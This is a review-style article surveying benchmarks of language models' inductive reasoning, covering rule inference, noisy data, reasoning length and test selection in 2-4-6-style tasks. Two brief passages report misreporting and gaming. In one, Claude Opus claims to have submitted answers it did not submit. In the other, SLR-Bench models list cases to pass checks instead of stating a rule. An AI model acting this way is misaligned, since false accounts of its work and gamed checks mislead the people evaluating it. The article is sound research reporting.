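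String length is probably more important. The characteristic sample already contains every string of up to k letters, so any new string must be longer. In the smallest case, a seventh observation might be baab → bbab, which is harder to read than ba → bb and provides no new information. Several rules can apply to one long string, and if some of them delete letters, it's harder to tell which input letter produced which output letter. Repeating the original sample adds no long strings, so the comparison can't separate the effect of new data from the effect of longer strings.

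### How much of the task is induction?

Because the prompt gives the class and k, a solver can find the rules mechanically. To find how the last letter of ba changes, it compares ba → bb with b → b. The extra letter in the output is a b, so the a became a b. Doing this for every string in the characteristic sample gives a complete table, and the solver then only has to merge the entries into the shortest set of rules.

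This makes the task closer to deduction by elimination, like working out the base in Cheng and colleagues' addition problems. A short program could do it, so the low scores partly measure how well a model can make hundreds of careful comparisons in writing. Hua and colleagues give no scores for people, who would probably find it tedious to work through 680 observations.

Hua and colleagues recognise that a model could use a known algorithm, so they offer two versions to address this, though they report no scores for either. One doesn't reveal the class or k. The other uses functions that depend on both input and output, which no known algorithm can reliably learn from a finite sample.

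The benchmark's overall score also depends heavily on how it weights the problems. Its standard set has 1,080 functions with five to eight letters and three to five rules, and the benchmark weights each function by its number of possible windows. A function with eight letters and k = 4 therefore counts 164 times as much as one with five letters and k = 2. o3-mini's compatibility is 5.7% with these weights and 33.9% with their logarithms, which are much more even.

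### Rules that have to come in the right order

*PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that combinations of rules are hard to find. The test is based on historical linguistics, where researchers explain how old words became modern ones through a series of sound changes. The model is given words before and after a series of find-and-replace steps and has to work out the steps and their order.

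For example, one step might replace c with b and another might replace b with d. In that order, they turn "cab" into "bab" and then "dad". In the opposite order, they turn it into "cad" and then "bad". The model sees only the first and last words, so it has to infer the word in between.

The main set has 1,216 problems, each with 50 pairs of words and a series of 2 to 20 steps. Naik and colleagues accept any series that produces the right outputs, even if it differs from theirs. Still, every model, including GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, solved fewer than 5% of the hard problems with long series, even when it used much more computation to search for a solution.

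In the researchers' analysis, the number of steps predicted difficulty better than the types of interaction between steps did. They had expected the difficulty to come from these interactions, for instance when one step creates the letters that another replaces. But long series contain more pairs of steps that could interact, so the two causes are hard to separate completely.

The test is artificial, but its scores predicted open models' performance on real sound changes better than scores on other induction tests did.

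### When some observations are wrong

Real data often contain mistakes. When an observation contradicts a hypothesis, the solver has to decide whether the hypothesis or the observation is wrong. Qiu and colleagues had found that GPT-4 solved fewer list problems as they corrupted more of the observations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, tested this on more kinds of problem. (They are a different group from the one behind MIRAGE.)

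Each problem had ten observations, of which up to three were wrong, and the prompt warned that some might be. The model wrote its rule as a Python function, and it solved the problem only if the function gave the right output for each of ten new inputs.

The problems included 250 operations on lists of numbers, addition in bases 7, 8 and 9, and the Caesar, Atbash and keyboard ciphers. Atbash reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z. The keyboard cipher replaces the alphabet with the order of the keys on a keyboard, so A becomes Q and B becomes W. In the addition problems, the wrong observations were ordinary sums in base 10. In the other problems, the wrong observations had random letters or numbers in the output.

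The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the models wrote the function straight away, without intermediate reasoning.

| Wrong observations | GPT-4o, Caesar | GPT-4o, Atbash | GPT-4o, lists | DeepSeek-V3, Caesar | DeepSeek-V3, Atbash | DeepSeek-V3, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 48.0 | 39.9 | 50.0 | 21.7 | 43.1 |
| 1 of 10 | 75.3 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 40.8 |
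| 2 of 10 | 75.3 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 35.3 |
| 3 of 10 | 64.7 | 22.7 | 26.1 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 30.5 |

Both models' scores on lists fell steadily as the number of wrong observations increased. The effect varied on the ciphers. GPT-4o did better on the Caesar cipher with one or two wrong observations than with none, while DeepSeek-V3 did much worse. Most of DeepSeek-V3's drop disappeared when it could reason step by step. It then solved 80.5% of the problems with one wrong observation, four percentage points less than with none.

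Li, Wang and colleagues argue that average scores hide instability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 65 of the 100 Atbash problems both with clean observations and with one wrong observation. The total stayed the same because, with the wrong observation, the model failed 15 problems it had solved with clean observations and solved 15 it had failed.

The wrong observation may not have caused these changes. Atbash is a single cipher, so all 100 problems have the same rule and differ only in their words. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the cipher in some attempts and not in others even when the observations were clean. If it had a 65% chance of success each time, regardless of the words, its two results would agree on about 55% of the problems (0.65² + 0.35²), but they agreed on 70%. Measuring the effect of the error would require knowing how often two attempts with the same clean observations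 agree, which Li, Wang and colleagues don't report.

The list problems give clearer evidence because they have many different rules. On these problems, one wrong observation reduced DeepSeek-R1's score from 76.0% to 68.4%. It failed 25 problems it had solved before and solved only 6 it had failed.

### Familiar rules and convenient excuses

Li, Wang and colleagues also found that models often chose a familiar rule that didn't fit. In one base-9 problem, a model compared ten outputs with the ordinary base-10 sums. The outputs were 1, 10 or 11 higher, but the model concluded that the rule was to add 10, which fits only four of them, while base-9 addition fits all ten. Even if each observation had a 10% chance of being wrong, these outputs would be at least 9⁶, or about 530,000, times as likely under base 9 as under "add 10".

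In an Atbash problem, a model noticed that the letters didn't all shift by the same amount. It suggested that some of the examples might be wrong, then settled on a shift of 21 places. The warning about mistakes is necessary for a fair test, but it also lets a model dismiss examples that should have made it drop its hypothesis.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that current models match memorised patterns instead of inferring abstract rules. That conclusion fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-V3. When the models reasoned step by step and one observation was wrong, GPT-4o solved 3% of the base-7 problems and 8% of the base-9 ones, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 77.5% and 67.5%. Neither base is common in ordinary text, yet DeepSeek-V3 solved most of the problems, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain GPT-4o's failure.

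The keyboard cipher differs in that the observations don't show how to encode any letters missing from the ten words, so the model has to recognise the keyboard to work them out. GPT-4o solved fewer than 5% of these problems even with clean observations, and it may have failed some of them because it didn't recognise the keyboard.

Wrong observations hurt performance less when models also proposed rules from only part of the data. Li, Wang and colleagues had models propose rules from each half of the observations and from the full set, used Python to find the rule that fitted the most observations, and then had the models revise it. If only one observation is wrong, one of the halves contains no errors. With this method, one wrong observation lowered scores by 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.6 to 8.5 points for the other methods.

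### Scores of newer models

Nobody appears to have published scores for models released in 2026 on InductionBench or on the problems that include wrong observations. The results above therefore describe models from 2024 and early 2025.

SLR-Bench, another test that varies the difficulty of its rules, has newer scores. The model sees labelled examples and writes a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The benchmark has 1,000 problems across 20 difficulty levels, which are divided into four groups. *SLR* (2025) introduced the benchmark and presented its results under the heading "LLMs Can't Do Induction at Scale". The table shows the percentage of problems solved in each group, using data from AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*.

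| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 31 | 2 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 96 | 43 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 99 | 85 | 52 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 98 | 71 | 54 |

GPT-5 solved half of the problems in the hard group, while GPT-4o solved almost none. The leaderboard doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

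Some models responded to hard problems by listing the cases. They wrote that train 1 is eastbound, train 2 isn't, and so on, instead of giving a rule about, say, red cars. AIML-TUDA detects this by renaming the trains, which makes a list useless but doesn't affect a real rule. On the 250 hard problems, o3-mini gave 102 such answers and GPT-5 gave one.

The hardest SLR-Bench problems are also difficult for programs built to search for rules. In *ReaComp* (2026), methods based on language models did well up to level 10 and then declined sharply, one of them to almost zero at levels 16 to 20. A symbolic solver did better at those levels than any other single system, but it found only 30 to 50% of the rules.

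## Does longer reasoning help or hurt?

Reasoning models got the best scores on InductionBench and SLR-Bench, which suggests that longer reasoning helps a model find a rule. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in four games with altered rules.

### Four games with special rules

Their version of chess has eight kinds of piece. Four follow ordinary rules, such as moving any number of squares diagonally. The other four follow special rules, such as moving any number of squares in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically, or jumping to the mirror-image position across the nearest blocking piece. The model isn't told the rules and has to state them after seeing a record of the moves.

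The other games also mix ordinary and special rules. In Texas hold'em, a hand with the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and jack (which counts as 11) beats three of a kind. In the dice game, a prime total beats even a triple. In blackjack, a prime total wins even if it is over 21.

Jin and colleagues compared four models without a reasoning stage (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) with four reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3 mini). Most models stated more than 90% of the ordinary rules correctly. On the special rules, the reasoning models did worse than the others in all four games. The table gives the average percentage of chess rules each model stated correctly. It also includes o1, which the researchers added as a closer match for GPT-4o.

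| Model | Reasoning model? | Ordinary rules | Special rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 99 | 41 |
| o1 | Yes | 99 | 17 |
| o3 | Yes | 99 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 93 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 96 | 14 |
| Grok-3 mini | Yes | 99 | 11 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 99 | 9 |

Each chess rule appears in 150 games, so the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large to be due to chance. The dice and blackjack results are less precise because each rule appears in only 18 games.

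### Is reasoning the cause?

The models differ in more than reasoning. The main comparison used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B is also small. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 is fairer because OpenAI released the two versions only four months apart, but their training still differed.

Jin and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to think step by step in the chess game, which hardly changed its scores. However, the prompt told the model to extract the rule first and explain its reasoning afterwards. The explanation came too late to affect the rule, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning before an answer.

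The marking may also have lowered the models' scores. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule meant the same as the intended one, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges in all 100 cases they checked. But neither GPT-4o nor the human judges were asked whether the stated rule fitted the moves. In one example, a piece goes from c3 to f4, three columns across and one row up. The intended rule is a straight move followed by one diagonal step, so the piece goes two squares across and then one diagonally. The model answered that the piece moves straight and then one square vertically, which would also take it to f4. Jin and colleagues count this answer as an error. Other moves could distinguish the two rules, but the researchers don't report checking that every game included them.

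### How errors build up over a chain of steps

To explain the results, Jin and colleagues treat the model's current answer as a point some distance from the correct one. At each step, the model asks itself a smaller question, answers it and adjusts its position. The error after step k is

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ) eₖ₋₁ + γₖεₖ

Here eₖ₋₁ is the error before the step. The number αₖ, between −1 and 1, measures how well the question directs the model toward the correct answer. At 1 it directs the model straight there, at 0 it is useless, and below 0 it leads the model away. The weight γₖ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model responds to the step, and εₖ is random noise in its answer to the question.

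Squaring this error and averaging over the noise gives the expected error after N steps:

E(N) = b₀ ∏ᵢ₌₁ᴺ (1 − γᵢᾱ)² + σ² Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ γᵢ² ∏ⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ᴺ (1 − γⱼᾱ)² + Δ(N)

- b₀ is the squared error of the initial guess, and ᾱ is the average of α. The product after b₀ shows how much of that error is left after N steps.
- σ² is the variance of the noise. The sum adds the noise from every step, after later steps have reduced it.
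- Δ(N) is extra error that arises because some questions are better aimed than others.

The formula doesn't support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that the error must fall until the chain reaches some best length and then rise. If γ is 0.5, α is 0.8 and σ² is 0.64 at every step, each step multiplies the squared error by 0.36 and adds 0.16. An error that starts at 1 falls to 0.52, 0.35 and 0.28, and settles at 0.25 without ever rising. One that starts at 0.04 rises to 0.17 and 0.22, and also approaches 0.25. With constant weights, longer reasoning therefore helps a model whose first guess is poor and hurts one whose first guess is good.

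The error can fall and then rise if later steps are worse than earlier ones. For example, if α drops to −0.8 after two good steps, the third step raises the error from 0.35 to 0.84. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) also distinguishes errors that accumulate from errors that later steps amplify.

In experiments, there is often a best length for a chain of reasoning. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rises and then falls as the chain grows, and that the best length is shorter for more capable models. But a long chain isn't harmful in itself. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the 16 open-weight models tested could still follow a simple chain of deductions after 128 steps. Those steps were easy and the rules were given, whereas a model looking for a rule may go wrong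 at any step and has no proof that its reasoning is correct.

Nobody has measured α, γ or σ in a real model, so the formula illustrates how reasoning could hurt but doesn't show that it did in these games.

### What went wrong in the reasoning

Jin and colleagues also sorted the failures of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3 mini by type, based on reading the models' reasoning. Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 and agreed on 90. The table shows the lowest and highest share of each type across the three models and four games.

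| Type of failure | What the model did | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Asked about features that had nothing to do with the rule | 3–14% |
| Maths overuse | Did arithmetic on things like board positions or card suits | 40–61% |
| Overgeneralisation | Drew a broad rule from too few observations | 10–29% |
| Hallucinated rule | Invented a rule that nothing in the game supported | 11–26% |
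| Summary | Reasoned correctly but misstated the rule at the end | 1–8% |

In the theory, a summary error means stopping too early or too late, but in the printed example, a model worked out one rule and then wrote down a different one. The low share of summary errors is therefore only weak evidence that the length of the reasoning chain seldom mattered.

Some of the printed failures are easy to check. In one, the piece moves in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. The model noted moves of (2,8) and (2,11), and another from b1 to i3, which is seven columns across and two rows up. All three moves contain a 2, which is the clue to the rule. The model instead calculated straight-line distances and concluded that the piece can go anywhere within a distance of about 8. But the (2,11) move it had noted covers about 11.2, which contradicts that conclusion.

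In another, a model proposed that a piece can land only where the column and row numbers add up to a prime. The move it was discussing ended on e4, which is column 5, row 4, and their sum, 9, isn't prime. In both cases, checking the rule against moves the model had already written down would have shown that the rule was wrong.

### How much the structured prompts recovered

Jin and colleagues wrote three prompts to reduce these errors. One instructs the model to list the pieces and their features, propose rules, and then check them. Another gives the model an example of reasoning to imitate. The third limits the output to 1,000 tokens and tells the model to stop once the answer is clear. The table shows the average percentage of special chess rules that each model stated correctly.

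| Model | No extra prompt | Set steps | Sample reasoning | Length limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 22 | 45 | 30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 18 | 36 | 17 | 41 |
| Grok-3 mini | 11 | 14 | 31 | 18 | 30 |
| QwQ-32B | 9 | 10 | 23 | 14 | 22 |

With all three prompts, o3 scored higher than GPT-4o's 41%. However, the sample reasoning gives useful hints. It mentions pieces that swap places, diagonal moves and symmetry around a pivot, which all occur in the special rules, and it ends with the instruction "There's no need for math here". Jin and colleagues report no GPT-4o scores with the same prompts, so the comparison favours o3.

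The length limit raised o3's score by 13 points but DeepSeek-R1's by only 3, and o3 still did worse than GPT-4o. Because the limit gives no hints about the rules, o3's gain is better evidence that long reasoning was part of its problem.

### Evidence from other tests

Other studies from the same period also found that reasoning can hurt. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered scores on MIRAGE, as it had for GPT-4 on ACRE. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study, compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers from 16 models on nine case-prediction datasets. Direct answers were right about 5 percentage points more often, and in the two datasets where the researchers varied the number of examples, the gap grew as they added more.

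Reasoning seems to lower accuracy partly because it puts more text between the examples and the answer. When Zheng, Chen and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. Moving the model's reasoning in front of the examples recovered some of the lost accuracy. The models were also worse at stating the rule than at applying it, and relying on a wrong rule could make them miss a case they would have got right by answering directly.

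But full-scale reasoning models didn't always do worse. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, and DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, averaged 26.5%. The reasoning model's disadvantage disappears in this comparison. The two models are also more closely matched than those in the chess game, which used a much smaller version of DeepSeek-R1.

Reasoning models have also done much better than other models on some tests of induction. o3-mini was far ahead on InductionBench. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), the best reasoning model discovered 75% of hidden categories, compared with 41% for the best model without reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI rise with its reasoning effort.

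### What could reconcile the results

Longer reasoning helps most when the model can use it to test its guesses. In a cipher puzzle, for example, it can apply a proposed rule to each word and check whether the letters match. DeepSeek-V3 solved far more cipher problems containing a wrong observation when it reasoned step by step. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models often succeed by recovering after they notice a failure. On one set of mathematics problems, they recovered from 41% of detected failures, compared with 18% for models without reasoning. On a logic test that rewarded quick pattern matching, the reasoning models recovered less often and scored lower overall.

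Models can also test the chess rules against the moves, as the two printed failures show, but they didn't always do so. A model that misses a contradiction may then base later steps on a bad guess, which corresponds to a negative α in the formula.

Evidence from newer models suggests that carrying too much earlier reasoning forward does harm. *Think Through a Bottleneck* tested a method in which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro work out a rule, discard their working notes and write a program from the rule. If the program fails, the model revises the rule and rewrites the program in a fresh context. Compared with revising the program directly, this raised GPT-5.5's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 51.9% to 60.6% and Gemini's from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both methods discard rejected drafts, so the gains don't come only from discarding them. A version that wrote down the same kind of rule without separating the stages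 did substantially worse, which suggests that the separation matters.

The generation of the model probably matters too. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that run experiments, found that among the models compared, only the Claude 5.5 generation began to make a needed correction when given more reasoning. Longer reasoning can also appear harmful for a practical reason. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus reached the test's limit on input text in 33 of 198 runs and then failed to submit an answer, although in 16 of those runs it reported that it had.

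### Which part of the 2025 claim still holds?

Nobody appears to have published results for the four games on models released in 2026. Newer comparisons that vary only the amount of reasoning use other tasks, and their results are mixed. In *CaveBench* (2026), in which models infer the hidden state of physical systems from images, more reasoning effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B given one example scored 81.9% with reasoning and 89.9% without. For Gemma 4 31B, reasoning made almost no difference on four of the tasks.

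Longer reasoning can make a model worse at finding a rule. The best evidence comes from tests in which models from 2024 and 2025 had to state an unusual rule from a few observations, without feedback or a program to test their guesses. It is no longer true that reasoning models are generally worse at induction, and this was already doubtful in 2025.

Reasoning can also hurt performance on some patterns that are easier to pick up than to put into words. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Liu and colleagues in which models judged whether new strings of letters followed an artificial grammar. Reasoning lowered the models' accuracy, and people also do worse on such tasks when they have to explain their thinking.

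## Can models choose the tests that reveal a rule?

In InductionBench, MIRAGE and most other tests of induction, researchers choose the observations and the model only has to explain them. Scientists and programmers also have to decide what to test. Someone who is good at explaining observations may still collect uninformative ones.

### The 2-4-6 task

The best-known task of this kind comes from psychology. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find it, the students wrote other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

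Suppose a student thinks the rule is "even numbers rising by two". The table shows three sets the student might try.

| Numbers | Student expects | Wason's answer | Effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Fits | Fits | None, because both rules predict this answer |
| 6, 4, 2 | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | None, because both rules predict this answer |
| 1, 2, 3 | Doesn't fit | Fits | Shows that it is wrong |

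The student could continue with 20, 22, 24 and 100, 102, 104 and never find the mistake. These sets rule out some other ideas, such as "numbers that add up to 12", which one student proposed. But they can't distinguish the student's rule from the true one, because every set of even numbers rising by two is also in increasing order.

Only six students got the rule right the first time, and another 15 found it after one or more wrong answers. The six had tried eight sets on average before answering, compared with 3.7 for the students whose first answer was wrong. Wason also compared each set with the reasons the student had written down. For every set that agreed with those reasons, the six tried an average of 1.79 that didn't, while the others tried 0.24. More than half the time, students who heard that a rule was wrong then tried another set that fitted it. One student offered the rejected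 rule as a new one, restated in longer words.

### When can a test refute a hypothesis?

Psychologists often call this habit confirmation bias. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that the label confuses the type of test with whether it can refute the hypothesis. A positive test tries a case that should fit the rule if the hypothesis is right, and a negative test tries one that shouldn't. Either can refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The table uses their examples for the hypothesis "increasing by 2".

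| The hypothesis is | True rule | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Increasing numbers | None | 2, 4, 7 (fits) |
| Partly right | Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 (doesn't fit) | 4, 6, 2 (fits) |
| Too broad | Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 (doesn't fit) | None |
| Correct | Increasing by 2 | None | None |

A hypothesis can also share no cases with the true rule, and then every positive test refutes it. That can't happen if a student's hypothesis fits 2, 4, 6, because those numbers fit the true rule too.

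In practice, people don't know which row they are in. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests are often the better choice if the property is rare. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property, and suppose the hypothesis picks out the same share. Then

P(a positive test refutes it) / P(a negative test refutes it) = (1 − p) / p

For example, suppose 100 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a hypothesis about its cause predicts that 100 people have it, of whom 50 do. A positive test, which checks someone in the predicted group, has a 50% chance of refuting the hypothesis. Testing someone outside the group has a 5.6% chance, one-ninth as high, because the other 50 patients are spread among 900 people.

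Increasing sequences are also fairly rare, making up about a sixth of all three-number sequences. Positive tests fail in the 2-4-6 task because Wason designed it so that the hypothesis is much narrower than the rule, which means the formula doesn't apply. A solver that can list its hypotheses and their probabilities could calculate which test is likely to be most informative instead of relying on either habit.

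### Choosing tests and interpreting them

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) adapted the task for language models, using 50 hidden rules about three numbers. For each rule, a model started without an example, could test up to 30 sets of three numbers, and then had one chance to write the rule in Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 14 of the 50 rules, followed by o1-mini with 13 and o1-preview with 12.

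Some models wasted many of their tests. DeepSeek-V2.5, for example, used about 27 tests per rule, and almost 10 of them repeated earlier ones. Other models stopped early. For example, o1-preview used only eight tests on average, although it could have used 30.

In another experiment, models had to find the rules from tests that other models had chosen. o1-mini found 19 rules using tests chosen by a version of GPT-4o, six more than when it chose its own. Banatt and colleagues tried many pairings, so some of this gain may be luck. Still, the result suggests that a model can be better at interpreting evidence than at collecting it.

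### Prompts that encourage negative tests

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) used starting numbers that fit four rules at once. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime numbers", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime", and each of these is the hidden rule in one game. In each of 80 games, the model alternated for 45 rounds between stating its current hypothesis and testing a new set of numbers. It succeeded if any of its hypotheses was right, which is more lenient than WILT, where the model gets only one guess.

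Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 73% of games and GPT-4o in 11%. Whenever GPT-4o succeeded, it had stated the rule before running any tests. In the other 71 games, it did not find the rule in 45 rounds of testing.

Jhaveri and colleagues also measured each model's ratio of negative to positive tests. Gemini's was 0.66, between the averages for Wason's successful and unsuccessful students, although the different rules and scoring make this a rough comparison. Models with higher ratios generally found more rules. But reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so more negative tests can't explain that improvement.

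The ratio also counts some good tests as signs of bias. If the hidden rule is "all prime numbers" and the model's hypothesis is "all positive", then 4, 6, 8 is a positive test that refutes the hypothesis. No negative test could refute it, because every prime is positive.

They then tried two prompts based on experiments with people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the last example and test numbers with the opposite feature. Dual-Goal asks for two rules, one for sets that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for sets that don't, called MED. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which these labels greatly improved people's success at the 2-4-6 task. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated MED as a rule of its own and ran positive tests of both rules.

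The table gives average success rates, as percentages. The three Qwen3 models appear in both rows because they can run with or without reasoning.

| Models | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42 | 55 | 57 |
| Five without reasoning | 19 | 25 | 13 |

The average improvement that Jhaveri and colleagues report, from 42% to 56%, therefore applies to models with reasoning. Even for those models, the effect depended on the rule. With Dual-Goal, Gemini solved 14 of 15 games about positive and negative numbers, up from 6, but only 8 of 15 about odd and even numbers, down from 13. QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59% with Think-in-Opposites, although its ratio hardly changed. The prompt may have helped it choose better tests of both kinds.

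Training can have a similar effect. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. The model then found more rules without the prompt and was better at correcting its answers in mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 33% before training. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, improved from 73% to 80%, which could be due to chance.

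### FalsifyBench: finding a category of words

Models have probably read about the original 2-4-6 task, so Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words. In FalsifyBench, the hidden rule is one of five broad categories (animal, artifact, body part, food or plant), but the three starting words come from a narrower category within it. The model has up to 20 turns, and on each turn it either tests three more words or guesses the rule. A second copy of the model, called the oracle, is given the rule and reports whether all three words fit or whether the guess is right.

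In one game, GPT-5.2-Chat started with "thermoreceptor", "lateral line" and "third eye", and first suspected the rule was about sense organs. After a wrong guess, it tested "heart", "kidney" and "lung". Under its hypothesis, these words shouldn't have fitted the rule, but they did. On the seventh turn, it guessed "anatomical body parts" and won.

Twelve models each played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat, the best reasoning model, won 75%, and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. DeepSeek-V3.1 won 41%, the most of any instruction-tuned model (these models don't have a reasoning stage). Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, won only 12% and 21%, less than any of the instruction-tuned models.

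Models that made more positive tests tended to win fewer games. The rank correlation was −0.78, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the instruction-tuned models.

### Poor tests or faulty feedback?

A player might also lose because the oracle gives it wrong answers. To separate this from the player's choice of tests, Bertolazzi and colleagues had a person check one randomly chosen test and one guess from each game. They then fitted a logistic regression to all 1,200 games:

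log-odds of winning = 1.96 − 4.15 × (share of positive tests) − 0.12 × (faulty feedback) + model effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. Faulty feedback is 1 if the person found a mistake and 0 otherwise. The model effect allows for some models being better for other reasons. For an average model with accurate feedback, the chance of winning is about 71% if a quarter of its tests are positive and 24% if three quarters are. With faulty feedback, the chances are 69% and 22%.

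This supports the view that the tests matter more, but it probably understates the effect of bad feedback. In a game with ten tests and one wrong answer, checking a single random test would miss the error nine times out of ten. Many games marked as having accurate feedback may have included mistakes, which would make the two groups look more alike. A better comparison is between models whose oracles were about equally reliable. Among these, GLM-5 won 58% of its games, MiniMax-M2.5 won 35% and GPT-5-Nano won 12%.

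The regression doesn't prove that positive tests cause losses, either, because a model that is already failing to find the rule may start proposing odd hypotheses and running positive tests of them. Half of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in games it lost, compared with a fifth in games it won.

In one game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, better tests wouldn't have helped much, because it already had the evidence it needed. The rule was "artifact", and the starting words were "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid". By turn 14, the model had learned that gears, chairs, cars, desks and sofas fitted the rule and that the set "rock", "tree" and "river" didn't. It never guessed "man-made objects", which fitted all the evidence, and instead guessed "contains the letter 'o'" and later "countable nouns". Rules about spelling or other surface features of the words came up in 92% of the games it lost.

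### What FalsifyBench rewards

The starting words come from a narrow category, so a player's first hypothesis is usually too narrow, and only negative tests can refute it. Almost every model was in this position on more than half of its test turns. The games are built to reward negative tests, but Bertolazzi and colleagues say these tests aren't always better.

The strong correlation therefore partly reflects the design. It doesn't show whether GPT-5.2-Chat would switch to positive tests if its hypothesis were too broad, such as "animal" when the rule was "mammal". Games that mixed the two situations without telling the player which one applied would test this.

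### How people compare

FalsifyBench has no human scores, but *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) compares people and models on the same task. Both experimented with a "Nexiom machine" that had 32 possible explanations. The people who worked out the whole explanation correctly narrowed these down more efficiently than any model. That comparison leaves out the less successful people, so it doesn't show that an average person would beat the models. Both people and models needed more tests when the machine worked only with a combination of items. Testing items one at a time then reveals little, because no single item makes the machine work.

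People may also choose tests in a more orderly way than models do. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), many people looked for potion recipes by trying the first ingredient with the second, then the first with the third, and so on. They followed such a pattern about 13 times on average, though this varied widely, and no model showed a similar pattern. The models didn't necessarily choose worse tests, since other strategies could also work.

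### When the rule changes without warning

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) makes models gather their own evidence, as does ARC-AGI-3, in which players learn a game's rules by acting. The models make decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. For each case, the model receives the values of several fields and chooses one of four actions, ranging from the weakest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule uses some of the fields to determine the best action. For example, it might take a weighted sum of those fields, or require all of them to pass a threshold.

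Before each batch of cases, the model can invent its own cases and see how well every action would do on them. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. A new field replaces one that mattered, and the effect of another field reverses.

The table shows results for six of the eight models, over 256 episodes. Random choices would score 0, and the best possible score is 100. The last column shows how accurately each model identified what had changed, also out of 100.

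| Model | Score | Cases invented per episode | Identifying the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67 | 88 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62 | 99 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 53 | 113 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 23 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The study gives no human scores for comparison, and it didn't include GPT-6 Astra.

Wang and colleagues ran three variations to find out what limited the models. When the rule stayed the same, scores rose by 6.2 points on average. Scores rose by 9.4 points when models could still see the cases they had already decided, which the software normally removes. When models had to invent a minimum number of cases before each batch, the average number they invented rose from 34 to 54, but scores fell by 2.0 points.

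Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is in choosing informative cases, rather than testing too little. The results fit this explanation, but the study didn't directly measure how informative each case was. The decided cases also come from the same kind of data as the next ones, so a model could have done better by adapting a similar case without understanding the rule.

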